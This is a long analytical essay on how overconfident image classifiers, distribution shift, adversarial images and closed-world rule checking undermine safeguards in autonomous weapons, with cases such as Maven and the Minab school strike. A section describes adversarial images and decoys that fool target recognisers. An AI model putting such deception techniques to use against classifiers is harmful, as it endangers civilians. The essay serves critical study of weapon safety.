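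Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the problem widely known with *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They tuned their networks on ordinary images and then tested them on distorted versions of the test images. They used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each, giving 80 distorted test sets for each of two image collections. They compared an uncorrected network with several remedies, including dropout and ensembles. Dropout runs the network many times on the same image, switching off different neurons at random each time, and averages the scores. An ensemble averages the scores of several networks that started training from different random weights. The table gives the upper quartile of the ECE, meaning that a quarter of the distorted test sets had an error at least this large.

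| Method | ECE on distorted CIFAR-10 | ECE on distorted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.288 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.180 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.174 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.110 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling helped, but much less than it does on undistorted images. It applies a single temperature, set by how overconfident the network was on the tuning images. That temperature is too low when the images get harder and the network becomes more overconfident. In a separate test on advertising data with some input features scrambled, the scores were slightly worse with temperature scaling than without it.

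Ensembles work because their members tend to agree on images like the training data and to disagree elsewhere. If three networks give "soldiers" scores of 0.98, 0.55 and 0.30, the average is 0.61, which fails a threshold of 0.8 that the first network alone would have passed. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals, so the advantage did not come from size. Five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. An ensemble needs no information about field conditions, but five networks need five times the computing power of one, which is a lot for a small drone. The members also learn from the same images, so if none of those images shows a farmer at dusk with a long tool, they may all make the same mistake.

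Hekler and colleagues found that older networks became more overconfident on shifted images, while current ones stayed close to calibrated and in some tests had a lower ECE than on ordinary images. This may be partly because some current networks start out underconfident. ConvNeXt's scores on ordinary ImageNet pictures were about nine percentage points too low, so its accuracy could fall by that much before the same scores became too high. If so, a developer who used temperature scaling to raise those scores on the tuning images would remove that margin.

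The broadest recent evidence comes from Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 networks on eight tasks and tested them on natural changes, such as new hospitals, scanners and camera locations, instead of artificial distortions. Half of the tasks also had new class proportions. Networks that started from foundation models (large networks already trained on broad data) were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction the team applied. Ensembles of three improved calibration further, especially when the team corrected each member before averaging. Methods designed for shifted data did not reliably beat simpler ones.

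For a single network, the most effective addition was to mix a few unrelated photographs of textures into the images used to choose the temperature. About one texture photograph for every ten ordinary images worked well, even for medical scans, which look nothing like textures. This requires no knowledge of the field, but it often made calibration worse on familiar images. The extra pictures probably raise the temperature and so lower all the scores. In a weapon, that would mean more needless vetoes in familiar conditions but fewer missed vetoes elsewhere, which a cautious commander might accept.

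Even so, large calibration errors can remain. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on images of everyday objects in three visual styles and tested them on a fourth. After temperature scaling, a network with standard training had an ECE of 3.1% on the familiar styles and 15.1% on the unseen one, where its accuracy fell from 63% to 34%. Their own training method removes fine detail from some training images so that the network relies more on shape. It reduced the ECE on the unseen style only to 13.9%.

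In their other results, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a standard network from 41.9% to 5.7% on satellite images from new regions, but raised the ECE from 25.8% to 36.2% on small photographs with artificial distortions. Nobody could have told from the tuning data which would happen. Other methods fit the correction to the new conditions directly, but they need labelled images from the target area or a good simulation of it. For a weapon, getting labelled images means collecting pictures of the battlefield and identifying the people in them before the battle.

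Object detectors can also miss an object entirely, so that it receives no score. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on street scenes from clear days and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table shows the accuracy of three of them, measured by mean average precision, which rewards a detector for finding objects and for avoiding false boxes.

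| Detector | Accuracy lost in fog | Accuracy lost at night | ECE, clear day | ECE, fog | ECE, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0% | 58% | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 50% | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 3% | 63% | 0.438 | 0.531 | 0.579 |

In fog, Faster R-CNN and DETR lost almost no accuracy, but their scores became less reliable, which a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed. YOLOv8n's expected calibration error (ECE) was slightly lower at night than on a clear day, but the share of people it found fell from 45% to 25%. Its few detections of people were still mostly correct, and the ECE does not count the people it missed. A low calibration error in the dark is therefore not evidence that a detector has found everyone. The bad-weather images came from a different collection, so cameras and streets changed along with the weather, and a view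 from a car differs from a view from a drone.

A threshold that limits missed objects in one kind of weather can fail in another. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a threshold so that a detector would miss at most 20% of objects. They used a method related to conformal prediction, whose guarantee holds only if future data resemble the tuning data. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, it stayed within the limit in all of them, but made between 1.6 and 6.2 false detections per image.

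Keeping misses within the limit produced many more false detections at night. A threshold set on clear days missed 28 to 36% of objects, and thresholds that brought misses back within the limit produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. If those were detections of civilians, whose presence should stop an attack, the rule checker would veto nearly every attack. The method also needs the current weather as an input, and the team's attempts to infer it from the camera image did not reliably identify fog.

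### Objects of no listed class

Softmax divides a total score of 1 among the listed classes, even when the picture shows none of them. If the classes are "soldiers" and "civilians", a scarecrow in an old army coat must be labeled as one or the other. This would be harmless if such objects received low scores, but their scores are often high.

In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its top score averaged 98% on images of those classes, 84% on photographs of house numbers, 86% on objects from other classes and 87% on random pixels. A network that treated all ten classes as equally likely would have a top score of 10%.

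Ovadia and colleagues found the same weakness outside photography, in networks trained to recognise ten kinds of bacteria from their DNA. When the test data also included DNA from 60 other kinds, fewer than 65% of the answers with scores of 0.9 or more were correct, even with the best method.

For one large family of networks there is a mathematical reason. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks whose neurons use the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Let $x$ be an input, written as a list of numbers, and let $\alpha x$ be the same list with every number multiplied by $\alpha$. The theorem says that for almost every $x$ and every $\epsilon > 0$, there are a factor $\alpha > 0$ and a class $k$ such that

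$$p_k(\alpha x) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

where $p_k(\alpha x)$ is the softmax score of class $k$ for the input $\alpha x$. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the score approaches 1. The proof has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input.
2. Moving outward from zero in a straight line, an input eventually enters one region that it never leaves. From there on, each logit rises or falls at a constant rate.
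3. The logit with the highest rate pulls away from the others, and the gaps grow in proportion to the distance. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the top score approaches 1.

For example, if three logits grow at rates of 0.3, 0.1 and 0 along the line, the top score is about 0.84 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 50$, ignoring constant terms. The theorem's only condition is that no two classes have exactly the same rates in any region, which a normally trained network would hardly ever violate. Temperature scaling does not help, because dividing the logits by 2 only doubles the distance at which the input gets the same score. Rejecting inputs with scores below a threshold does not help either, because these scores are high.

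The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values are bounded and an image therefore cannot move outward indefinitely. To test images within these limits, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images until a CIFAR-10 network gave a score of 99.9%, which took a median factor of about 8, and then clipped the pixel values to the permitted range. The network still gave scores above 95% to almost all the images.

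Not every kind of classifier gives high scores far from the training data. The same paper proves that radial basis function networks, an older design that compares each input with stored examples, give all classes nearly equal scores when the input is far from every example. The team described achieving the same with modern networks as an open problem.

The usual defence is a separate test for unfamiliar inputs, called out-of-distribution detection. The system gives each image a familiarity score and rejects those below a cut-off. Developers normally set the cut-off so that 95% of familiar images pass, then measure how many unfamiliar images also pass. The simplest familiarity score is the top softmax score itself. Another is the energy score, which uses the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. It is based on the logarithm of the logits' summed exponentials, which is 4.17 for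 logits of 4, 2 and 1. If all three logits fall by 10, the softmax scores stay the same but the logarithm drops to −5.83, which suggests that the image matches none of the classes well.

In a different approach, outlier exposure, developers add pictures of other things to the training data and train the network to give all its classes similar scores on them. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on 200 classes of photographs. The easy cases were pictures very different from those classes, and the hard cases were objects that resemble them. The table gives the share of unfamiliar pictures that passed as familiar.

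| Method | Hard cases accepted | Easy cases accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax score | 54.8% | 35.4% |
| Energy score | 60.2% | 34.9% |
| T2FNorm (changed training, no outlier pictures) | 55.7% | 25.3% |
| Extra class for "other" | 51.6% | 34.3% |
| AOE (outlier exposure) | 50.8% | 33.1% |

The best methods therefore let through about half of the hard cases and a quarter of the easy ones. Wan and colleagues used a small, 18-layer network, and larger ones may do better. On the hard cases, the best method was only about four percentage points better than the simplest test. The hard cases matter most for a weapon, because shepherds, armed police and people in surplus army clothing resemble soldiers more than a texture does.

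The proportion of unfamiliar objects also matters. Suppose that a drone sees 1,000 objects, of which 100 belong to classes it has learned and 900 are unfamiliar objects that resemble them. The familiarity test passes 95 of the familiar objects and about 450 of the unfamiliar ones, so more than 80% of what it passes is unfamiliar. The test removes only about half of the unfamiliar objects, and the rest can cause an attack if the classifier labels them as targets and scores them above the threshold.

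Outlier exposure also depends on which unfamiliar examples the developers thought to include in training. Tang and colleagues generated their own ambiguous training images by blending features of different classes. Their method cut the average top score from 84% to 13% on house numbers, but only from 86% to 65% on objects from other classes, and the error rate on familiar images rose from 5.8% to 7.5%. A familiarity test also cannot establish a target's legal status. For example, it may pass a soldier with raised hands who looks familiar and reject a camouflaged tank that looks strange.

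### Inputs chosen by an enemy

In war, unlike in the cases so far, somebody will design images to mislead the classifier. An enemy may try to hide real targets, which leads the weapon to hold its fire, or to draw fire towards something worthless or protected, and only drawing fire can produce a missed veto.

Decoys are the older method of deception. Any classifier that judges by appearance will rightly give a high "tank" score to a dummy that looks like a tank to the camera, and recalibrating that score cannot reveal that the dummy is empty. If the ethical governor treats the dummy as a real target, its proportionality step will allow civilian harm in order to destroy it. Other evidence, such as heat, movement or intelligence reports, can help, unless the decoy's builders imitated that too.

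Adversarial images are deliberately altered in ways that a person would barely notice but that make the network give a wrong answer. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes experiments in which slightly altered pictures led networks to label school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. It warns that similar manipulation on a battlefield could cause friendly fire or attacks on civilians.

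Hein and colleagues measured confidence scores on images altered to deceive a CIFAR-10 network. The top scores averaged 100% to three digits, and a genuine image scored higher than an altered one only about 3% of the time. Raising the confidence threshold would therefore remove correct answers before deceptive ones.

When the team trained a network to give low scores around noise images, the average score on altered images fell to 63%, but genuine images outscored altered ones only about half of the time, no better than chance. The researchers had full access to the network and changed the digital image, which is easier than deceiving a camera on a moving drone. But an enemy might get similar access by recovering crashed weapons. Investigators found unencrypted recognition code in the wreckage of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia.

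Developers defending a classifier have to decide in advance what an enemy might change and by how much, and the enemy can then do something else. An ordinary test set cannot give an error rate for this situation, because the enemy can adapt what the weapon sees to how the weapon works. Ensembles and additional sensors make deception harder but do not measure the remaining risk. Amoroso and colleagues want a person to act as the fail-safe, since no human operator would mistake a bus for an ostrich. An operator would catch many adversarial images, but not a convincing decoy if they have only the same camera picture.

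The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon could meet that standard in every test and then fail it once an enemy manipulates its sensor inputs.

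## What has been measured in military target recognition

Researchers mostly study calibration on photographs of everyday objects, medical scans and street scenes. The evidence on military systems is much more limited, and most of it comes from officials' remarks and leaked or quoted figures.

### Right 25% of the time, confident 90% of the time

In December 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well at finding a single surface-to-surface missile viewed from the side and above. When it had to find several missiles with a second sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead, its accuracy was about 25%, but it was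 90% confident in its answers. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and found this more worrying than the low accuracy.

If 90% was the average confidence score and 25% was the share of all answers that were correct, a confidence threshold would have given little protection. No score can exceed 1, so an average of 0.9 means that at least half of the answers scored 0.8 or more. Even if every correct answer scored that high, a threshold of 0.8 would have let through at least one wrong answer for every right one.

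The evidence is a senior officer's spoken remark, and the Air Force published no study to support it. The remark is credible because he had little reason to invent a failure in his own service's program. But the public doesn't know how many images the test used, whether anybody had calibrated the scores, or what the 25% measured. It could be the share of the program's reported missiles that were real, which in a weapon would lead to attacks on the wrong objects, or the share of real missiles that the program found, which would lead mostly to missed targets.

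The test also changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so the account doesn't show how much the angle alone mattered. A change in how common missiles were could have produced the same gap by itself. If missiles had made up half of the objects in the tuning data but only one in 28 in the new data, the odds that an object was a missile would have been 27 times lower. Calibrated scores of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) would then have been right 25% of the time (odds of 1 to 3), with no loss of recognition ability.

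Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that recognisers become brittle when too many of their training images come from one viewpoint. Developers of driverless cars can collect more pictures, but photographing Chinese or Russian missiles from every side is much harder. Military developers therefore increasingly generate artificial training images from real ones.

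The same shortage limits recalibration, because choosing a temperature for the overhead view requires labelled overhead images. Even with those images, temperature scaling might not have been enough. The top score in a two-class classifier is always at least 0.5, so no temperature could have lowered a score of 0.9 to 0.25.

Simpson's program was an experiment and is now five years old. Roschewitz and colleagues found that networks that start from large pretrained models stay better calibrated when conditions change, so a current recogniser might do better on the same test.

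### Maven

The Maven Smart System, built by the data analytics company Palantir, is the US military's main AI platform for finding targets. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen, classifies objects, recommends weapons and produces strike plans. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times quoted in March 2026, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

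These figures are better evidence than Simpson's remark because they come from the Pentagon's own data and include a human comparison. But they are out of date, since image recognition has improved a great deal since 2024 and Maven has changed with it. More recent public numbers describe its speed. GZERO Media (2026) cites the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who says that Maven now takes in more than 179 data feeds. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 afterwards, or about one every 17 seconds. Manson warns that this pace is eroding people's ability to check the results.

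The 2024 figures also contain no confidence scores, so they do not show whether a threshold would stop Maven's wrong identifications. The weather figure suggests that the scores could also be too high in bad weather. If engineers calibrated them on the overall mix of conditions, the average score would be 0.60. If that average did not fall in bad weather, it would be at least twice the share of correct answers there.

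Air Force Times also reports that Maven uses Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. This is not a rule checker like the ethical governor, because a rule checker must be able to refuse a strike and the report doesn't mention that ability.

Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told the same journalists that, by his estimate, automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them. He considers it suitable for large offensives against targets in the open. To protect civilians, his company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator.

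### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) could help with the drop in bad weather because it works in nearly all weather, as well as in the dark. It builds a detailed image from the radio echoes that a moving aircraft or satellite collects. SAR target recognition is also one of the few military uses of classifiers that have a large open literature.

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review from China's National University of Defense Technology, describes the classic system as a sequence of three stages. Prescreening searches a large scene for regions that might contain a target. Discrimination separates real targets from clutter (echoes from trees, buildings and the ground). Classification assigns each target a class, such as a type of vehicle.

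Only the last stage, classification, produces the class score, so a test on images already cropped to one vehicle measures only part of the system. If each stage correctly handles 90% of the vehicles that reach it, then out of 100 vehicles, prescreening finds 90, discrimination keeps 81, and classification labels about 73 correctly. Testing the classifier alone would give an accuracy of 90%.

Radar works in the dark but has other problems. In a radar image, a vehicle appears as a pattern of bright points where metal corners and flat surfaces reflect the signal back. Turning the vehicle, viewing it from a steeper angle, rotating its turret or fitting different equipment can change this pattern considerably, even when a person would still recognise the same tank in a photograph. Zhou and colleagues therefore want recognisers to cope with changes of pose, moving parts, hidden targets, unfamiliar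 sensors and jamming, and they warn that methods developed for photographs do not always work on radar images.

Good results on the standard data are weak evidence of this ability. Much of the field has tested its classifiers on MSTAR, a 1990s collection of radar images of military vehicles. According to Zhou and colleagues, an influential 2016 survey evaluated recognition mainly in settings like MSTAR's, not in complex urban clutter or scenes with several targets. A weapon is most likely to endanger civilians in such places.

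Zhou and colleagues list four criteria for judging a recogniser: accuracy, generalisation to new conditions, robustness to disturbance, and efficiency. Calibration is not among them, so a radar recogniser could do well on all four and still be badly overconfident.

### A wrong label from a sensor

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had misidentified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the soldiers acted on its recommendation.

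The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, which Brookings summarises, blamed a combination of factors, including how the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing and the battery's autonomous operation. The case shows how a false label can pass through both the rules and the human operators. However, it predates modern neural networks, and because the firing rules were among the causes, it is not an example of perfect rules acting on a false label.

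### A wrong label from a database

According to the best reporting, the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, had a different cause, though it looks similar at first. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and Iranian officials have put the toll at 175 or more. Within two weeks, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether Maven or another AI system had identified the school as a target.

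A preliminary military inquiry indicated that officers at US Central Command created the coordinates for the strike from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to The Irish Times' *US at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says* (2026), which carried a New York Times report. The agency's target coding labelled the building as military.

That label had once been correct, because the building had belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. A fence separating them went up between 2013 and 2016. The school gained three public entrances, a sports field and blue and pink walls. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* describes satellite images from December 2025 that show dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

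The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, which found that at least one American analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in 2019, using a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Other staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The central database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

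Several newsrooms have reported that the data was outdated, and satellite images confirm that the building's use had changed. The explanation of how the error got through relies on anonymous officials and a preliminary inquiry. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By late October, the Pentagon had not published them, and the role of AI remained unresolved (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

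Former military officials have blamed people, not AI, citing the old data that staff had fed into Maven. Software could still have contributed. Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* raises the possibility that Maven or a similar tool took in the old target codes without checking them. In that case, the AI may have taken an existing error and "laundered it into the strike package" by making it look like the result of fresh analysis.

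No classifier score would have revealed the mistake in the stored label. A database entry normally has no confidence score, so a program that reads it treats it as certain. A detector could have correctly reported "building, 0.99" for the site, and that score could have been well calibrated without indicating whether the building was a school or a naval facility.

A rule checker would have had the same difficulty. As with the unmapped cemetery, the database would not have put an assertion about a school on the ethical governor's blackboard, so no prohibition on attacking schools would have applied.

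A classifier might have helped in Minab if "school" had been one of its classes and it had received recent images. Its output would have contradicted the database and given somebody a reason to look again. Some targeting experts want automatic comparisons of this kind, for example with public services such as Google Maps. The comparison would work only if a disagreement stopped the strike until a person had resolved it.

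Developers could also lower the certainty of stored labels as they age. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of military buildings pass into civilian use each year. Ignoring buildings that change back, a label that was certainly correct when an analyst entered it would have a probability of $0.98^t$ of still being correct after $t$ years, or 96% after two years, 94% after three and 82% after ten. With a threshold of 0.95, the label would expire during the third year and somebody would have to check the building again. An armed force would have to estimate the real rate from its own records.

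Outdated target data caused disasters long before Maven. In 1999 the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly relying on an outdated map, according to Just Security. People can catch such errors, but the US had cut the staff who did this work. Air Force Times reports that in February 2026 the defence secretary reduced Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. American procedure also includes an optional review of the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone began that review for the strikes on Iran.

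### What the armed forces have not published

None of the public figures for Maven comes with a reliability diagram. Simpson's remark gives only the average confidence and the accuracy for a single experiment. To judge a threshold of 0.95, an outsider would need to know how many answers scored above it and what share of those were correct. The armed forces may have reliability diagrams for the systems they use, but they have not published any.

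Error rates for each class are also missing, and overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a test contains 950 military trucks and 50 ambulances. A program that labels every vehicle "military truck" is 95% accurate but misidentifies every ambulance. The important number for a veto is how often the system labels a protected person or object as a target, which can't be determined from Maven's 60% figure.

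The test conditions matter just as much. The Pentagon's figures separate good visibility from bad, but the published account omits the terrain, sensors, viewing angles and kinds of object in the images. It is also unclear whether the analysts who scored 84% had the same images and the same time to decide as Maven.

There is a case for keeping some of this secret, because an enemy who learned that a recogniser fails in fog or from directly overhead would know when to move their vehicles. That is a reason to withhold the details from the public, but not from the lawyers and commanders who approve the weapon. An armed force could also publish how often its systems mistake civilians for combatants without revealing which conditions cause the errors. An enemy would learn little from that rate, but it would show the public how often a weapon's veto relies on a false identification.

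## What is lost when a score becomes a true-or-false symbol

Even a perfectly calibrated score affects the ethical governor's decision only once, when the evidence generator compares it with the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, scores of 0.81 and 0.999 for "soldiers" both become the assertion "target discriminated", and later steps have no record of the difference. If the scores are calibrated, 19 in 100 answers scored 0.81 are wrong, compared with 1 in 1,000 scored 0.999.

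Suppose a weapon identifies 900 targets with a score of 0.999 and 100 with a score of 0.81. About 20 of the 1,000 identifications will be wrong, and 19 of them will be among the 100 with the lower score. A person who saw the scores could set those 100 aside and avoid nearly all the errors, but the rule checker receives 1,000 identical symbols.

The loss matters most in the governor's proportionality step, which allows more civilian harm when the target is more important. For a convoy scored 0.81, there is a 19% chance that the bomb will destroy the wrong vehicles, so the expected military gain is smaller than for a convoy scored 0.999, but the governor permits the same collateral damage for both.

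The threshold also discards the scores for the other classes. Suppose a classifier scores one image 0.81 for "soldiers" and 0.18 for "civilians", and another 0.81 for "soldiers" and 0.18 for "no people". Both images produce the same symbol, even though the most likely error would kill civilians in the first case and hit a place with no people in the second.

Some evidence from robotics suggests that discarding the score hurts performance. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (2025) describes a planner for robots that handle everyday objects. The planner keeps calibrated probabilities for its symbols, and it outperformed an adapted method that outputs true-or-false symbols. The confidence interval for the gap was about 12 to 24 percentage points. The planner also modelled how its symbols depend on one another, so converting scores to true-or-false symbols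 may not explain the whole gap.

### Five symbols that must all be right

An attack usually depends on several symbols. In a version of the cemetery scenario in which the governor permits the attack, it has relied on five statements: the target is discriminated, it is a muster, it is inside the kill zone, there is no cultural landmark nearby, and there is no hospital nearby. Suppose each is right with a probability of 0.95. If the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one statement makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the probabilities multiply:

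$$P(\text{all five right}) = 0.95^5 \approx 0.774$$

Almost one permission in four then rests on at least one false statement, although every statement passed a threshold of 0.95.

Without independence, the probability can lie anywhere within a range:

$$1 - 5 \times 0.05 = 0.75 \;\le\; P(\text{all five right}) \;\le\; 0.95$$

In 100 permitted attacks, each of the five statements is wrong five times, which makes 25 errors. If every error falls on a different attack, 25 attacks contain an error and 75 have every statement right. This is the lower limit, because 25 errors cannot affect more than 25 attacks. If all five statements are wrong in the same five attacks, 95 attacks have every statement right. This is the upper limit, because any single statement is already wrong in five attacks.

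The true figure is probably above 0.77. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) argues that a detector's errors in class and position are unlikely to be independent, because a half-hidden, distant or blurred object is harder both to classify and to locate. If these errors tend to occur together, multiplying the two probabilities underestimates how often the detector gets both right.

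However, when errors occur together, one symbol cannot be used to check another. A classifier that mistakes mourners for soldiers will get both "discriminated" and "muster" wrong. An engineer who counted the two symbols as separate confirmations would be relying on one reading of one image.

If all five statements must be right with a probability of at least 0.95, however their errors are related, a designer can divide the permitted error of 0.05 by five and require 0.99 for each. If the errors were independent, the requirement would fall only to 0.9898, the fifth root of 0.95. With 20 statements and no assumption of independence, the requirement rises to 0.9975, and testers would have to verify an error rate of one in 400 for each symbol.

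These figures overstate the danger in one respect, because an attack may still be lawful when a symbol is wrong. The "muster" could really be a small convoy of enemy vehicles, for example. The probability that all the symbols are right is therefore a lower limit on the probability that the facts justify the attack.

Joining symbols with AND makes a permission stricter but a prohibition weaker. Suppose a rule forbids attacking a person who has raised their hands AND dropped their weapon, and the detector recognises each sign 90% of the time. It will recognise both signs in between 80% and 90% of the people who do both, so the rule will fail to protect up to one in five of them. Two separate prohibitions, either of which stops the attack, would protect at least 90% but would also cause more needless vetoes.

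### When an empty blackboard means "no"

The governor's prohibition on attacking cultural property has two conditions, "target discriminated" and "near a cultural landmark". The first is redundant because the governor already stops an attack when the target has not been discriminated. The veto therefore depends entirely on the second. At the unmapped cemetery that symbol is missing, and the governor treats the lack of evidence as permission.

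Logicians call this way of reasoning the closed-world assumption. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, described it as "everything that you don't know to be true may be assumed false". His example is an airline's database. If it contains no entry for a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse, a clerk concludes that the airline does not fly there. Storing every route an airline does not fly would be absurd, since false statements usually far outnumber true ones. But Reiter stresses that the assumption requires complete knowledge.

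The open-world assumption instead treats a missing statement as unknown. Reiter illustrates the difference with a list of which teachers teach which students. If a user asks who does not teach student B, a closed-world program returns every teacher without an entry for B, while an open-world program returns nobody because it does not treat a missing entry as proof. If the governor used the open-world assumption and still required every prohibition to be false, it could attack only after somebody had established that there was no hospital or landmark nearby.

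A long-standing principle in computer security is to refuse access by default and grant it only under stated conditions, as *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) advised. A mistake in such a system usually locks out somebody who should have access, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a system that grants access by default and lists whom to exclude lets somebody in, possibly without anyone noticing.

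Soldiers will report a drone that does not attack a tank, but if a drone kills farmers, there may be no witness on the side that launched it. After the test near Chasiv Yar, crews had to send piloted drones to find out what the AI drones had hit.

The governor uses both kinds of rule, and they react to errors in opposite ways.

| Rule | The symbol is missing although the fact is true | The symbol is present although the fact is false |
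|---|---|---|
| Attack only if the target is discriminated | Needless veto | Possible missed veto |
| Do not attack if a landmark is near | Possible missed veto | Needless veto |

An overconfident detector is dangerous when a rule permits an attack once some condition is proved, while a rule that forbids an attack when an object is detected can fail because the detector misses the object. A designer could reverse the landmark rule to "attack only if there is no landmark nearby". The new rule would block an attack near an unmapped cemetery unless something had produced the symbol "no landmark". This helps only if the system has a good reason to produce that symbol. If it does so whenever the detector finds nothing, the new rule permits the same attacks as the old one.

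The more often a detector misses people, the weaker the evidence that no civilian is present when it finds none. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 possible targets each have one civilian present. One detector tested by Mahin and colleagues found only 25% of the people in night-time street scenes. At that rate, it would miss 225 of the 300 civilians. Even if it never raised a false alarm, it would report "no civilians" at 925 targets and be wrong at 225 of them, or 24%. A detector that found 95% would miss 15 civilians, and 2% of its "no civilians" reports would be wrong.

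A rule that permits an attack only on proof needs measurements of how often the perception system misses each kind of protected person and object in the conditions of the mission. The rule limits the weapon's military usefulness, because each additional proof it requires can prevent an attack. In a village the weapon might never attack, though it could still be useful at sea or against a trench line that people have surveyed beforehand.

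Switching to open-world software, which treats missing facts as unknown, creates new problems. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, wrote missions for unmanned vehicles in an open-world formal language as part of a project at the US Naval Postgraduate School and the defence company Raytheon. Conditions meant to limit a mission sometimes caused the software to infer that additional, unnamed things existed. For example, if a rule says that every mission has a commander and the record lists none, such software can conclude that an unnamed commander exists, when the designers wanted an error message.

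Adding a third truth value is a simpler improvement. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, built a set of 1,000 reasoning problems whose answers are "true", "false" or "uncertain". "Uncertain" separates claims that the evidence does not settle from claims that it contradicts. A governor with this third value could stop an attack whenever "near a landmark" was true or uncertain.

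Adding "uncertain" as a third value does not remove the threshold problem. Gabriel and Wang's reasoning engine returns a number, which they convert to "true" if it is at least 0.50, "false" if it is at most 0.05, and "uncertain" otherwise. Results of 0.50 and 0.99 therefore both become "true".

### Which symbols could come from a map

Some of the symbols in the 2009 prototype need no classifier. The table lists where each could come from in a real weapon.

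| Symbol | Possible source | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target is inside a kill zone | Planners' map and position fixes | Jammed satellite navigation, or an error in locating the target |
| Hospital, apartment building or cultural landmark is near | Map | The site is unmarked, new or has changed use |
| Target is discriminated | Sensors and outside intelligence | Overconfident classifier |
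| Target is a muster, convoy or tank | Sensors | Often the same error as in the row above |
| Taxi is near | Sensors | The detector misses it, or it arrives after the last image |

The closed-world assumption is safe for kill zones because the planners create them. If they did not draw a zone, there is none. But a map of hospitals describes buildings that other people open, close and move, so a missing entry may only mean that nobody updated the map, as with the school in Minab. For taxis there is no list, and the only evidence that one is absent is that the detector did not find it.

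Taking symbols from maps where possible still has a clear benefit, because fog can make a classifier overconfident but does not change the map. It also makes errors less likely to coincide, since a classifier that mistakes mourners for soldiers does not affect whether the map shows a cemetery. In the original scenario, the map entry would have stopped the attack even if the drone had misidentified the people.

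### Thirty frames of the same mistake

Requiring many frames to agree makes a symbol much more reliable if the errors in different frames are independent, but may not help if they share a cause. Suppose a drone's camera delivers 30 images a second and its classifier mislabels farmers in 5% of frames. If the errors are independent, the probability of 30 wrong answers in a row is about $10^{-39}$. But if the errors all come from the one farmer in 20 who carries a tool that looks like a rifle from that angle, and the classifier mislabels him in every frame, the probability is 5%, the same as for a single frame.

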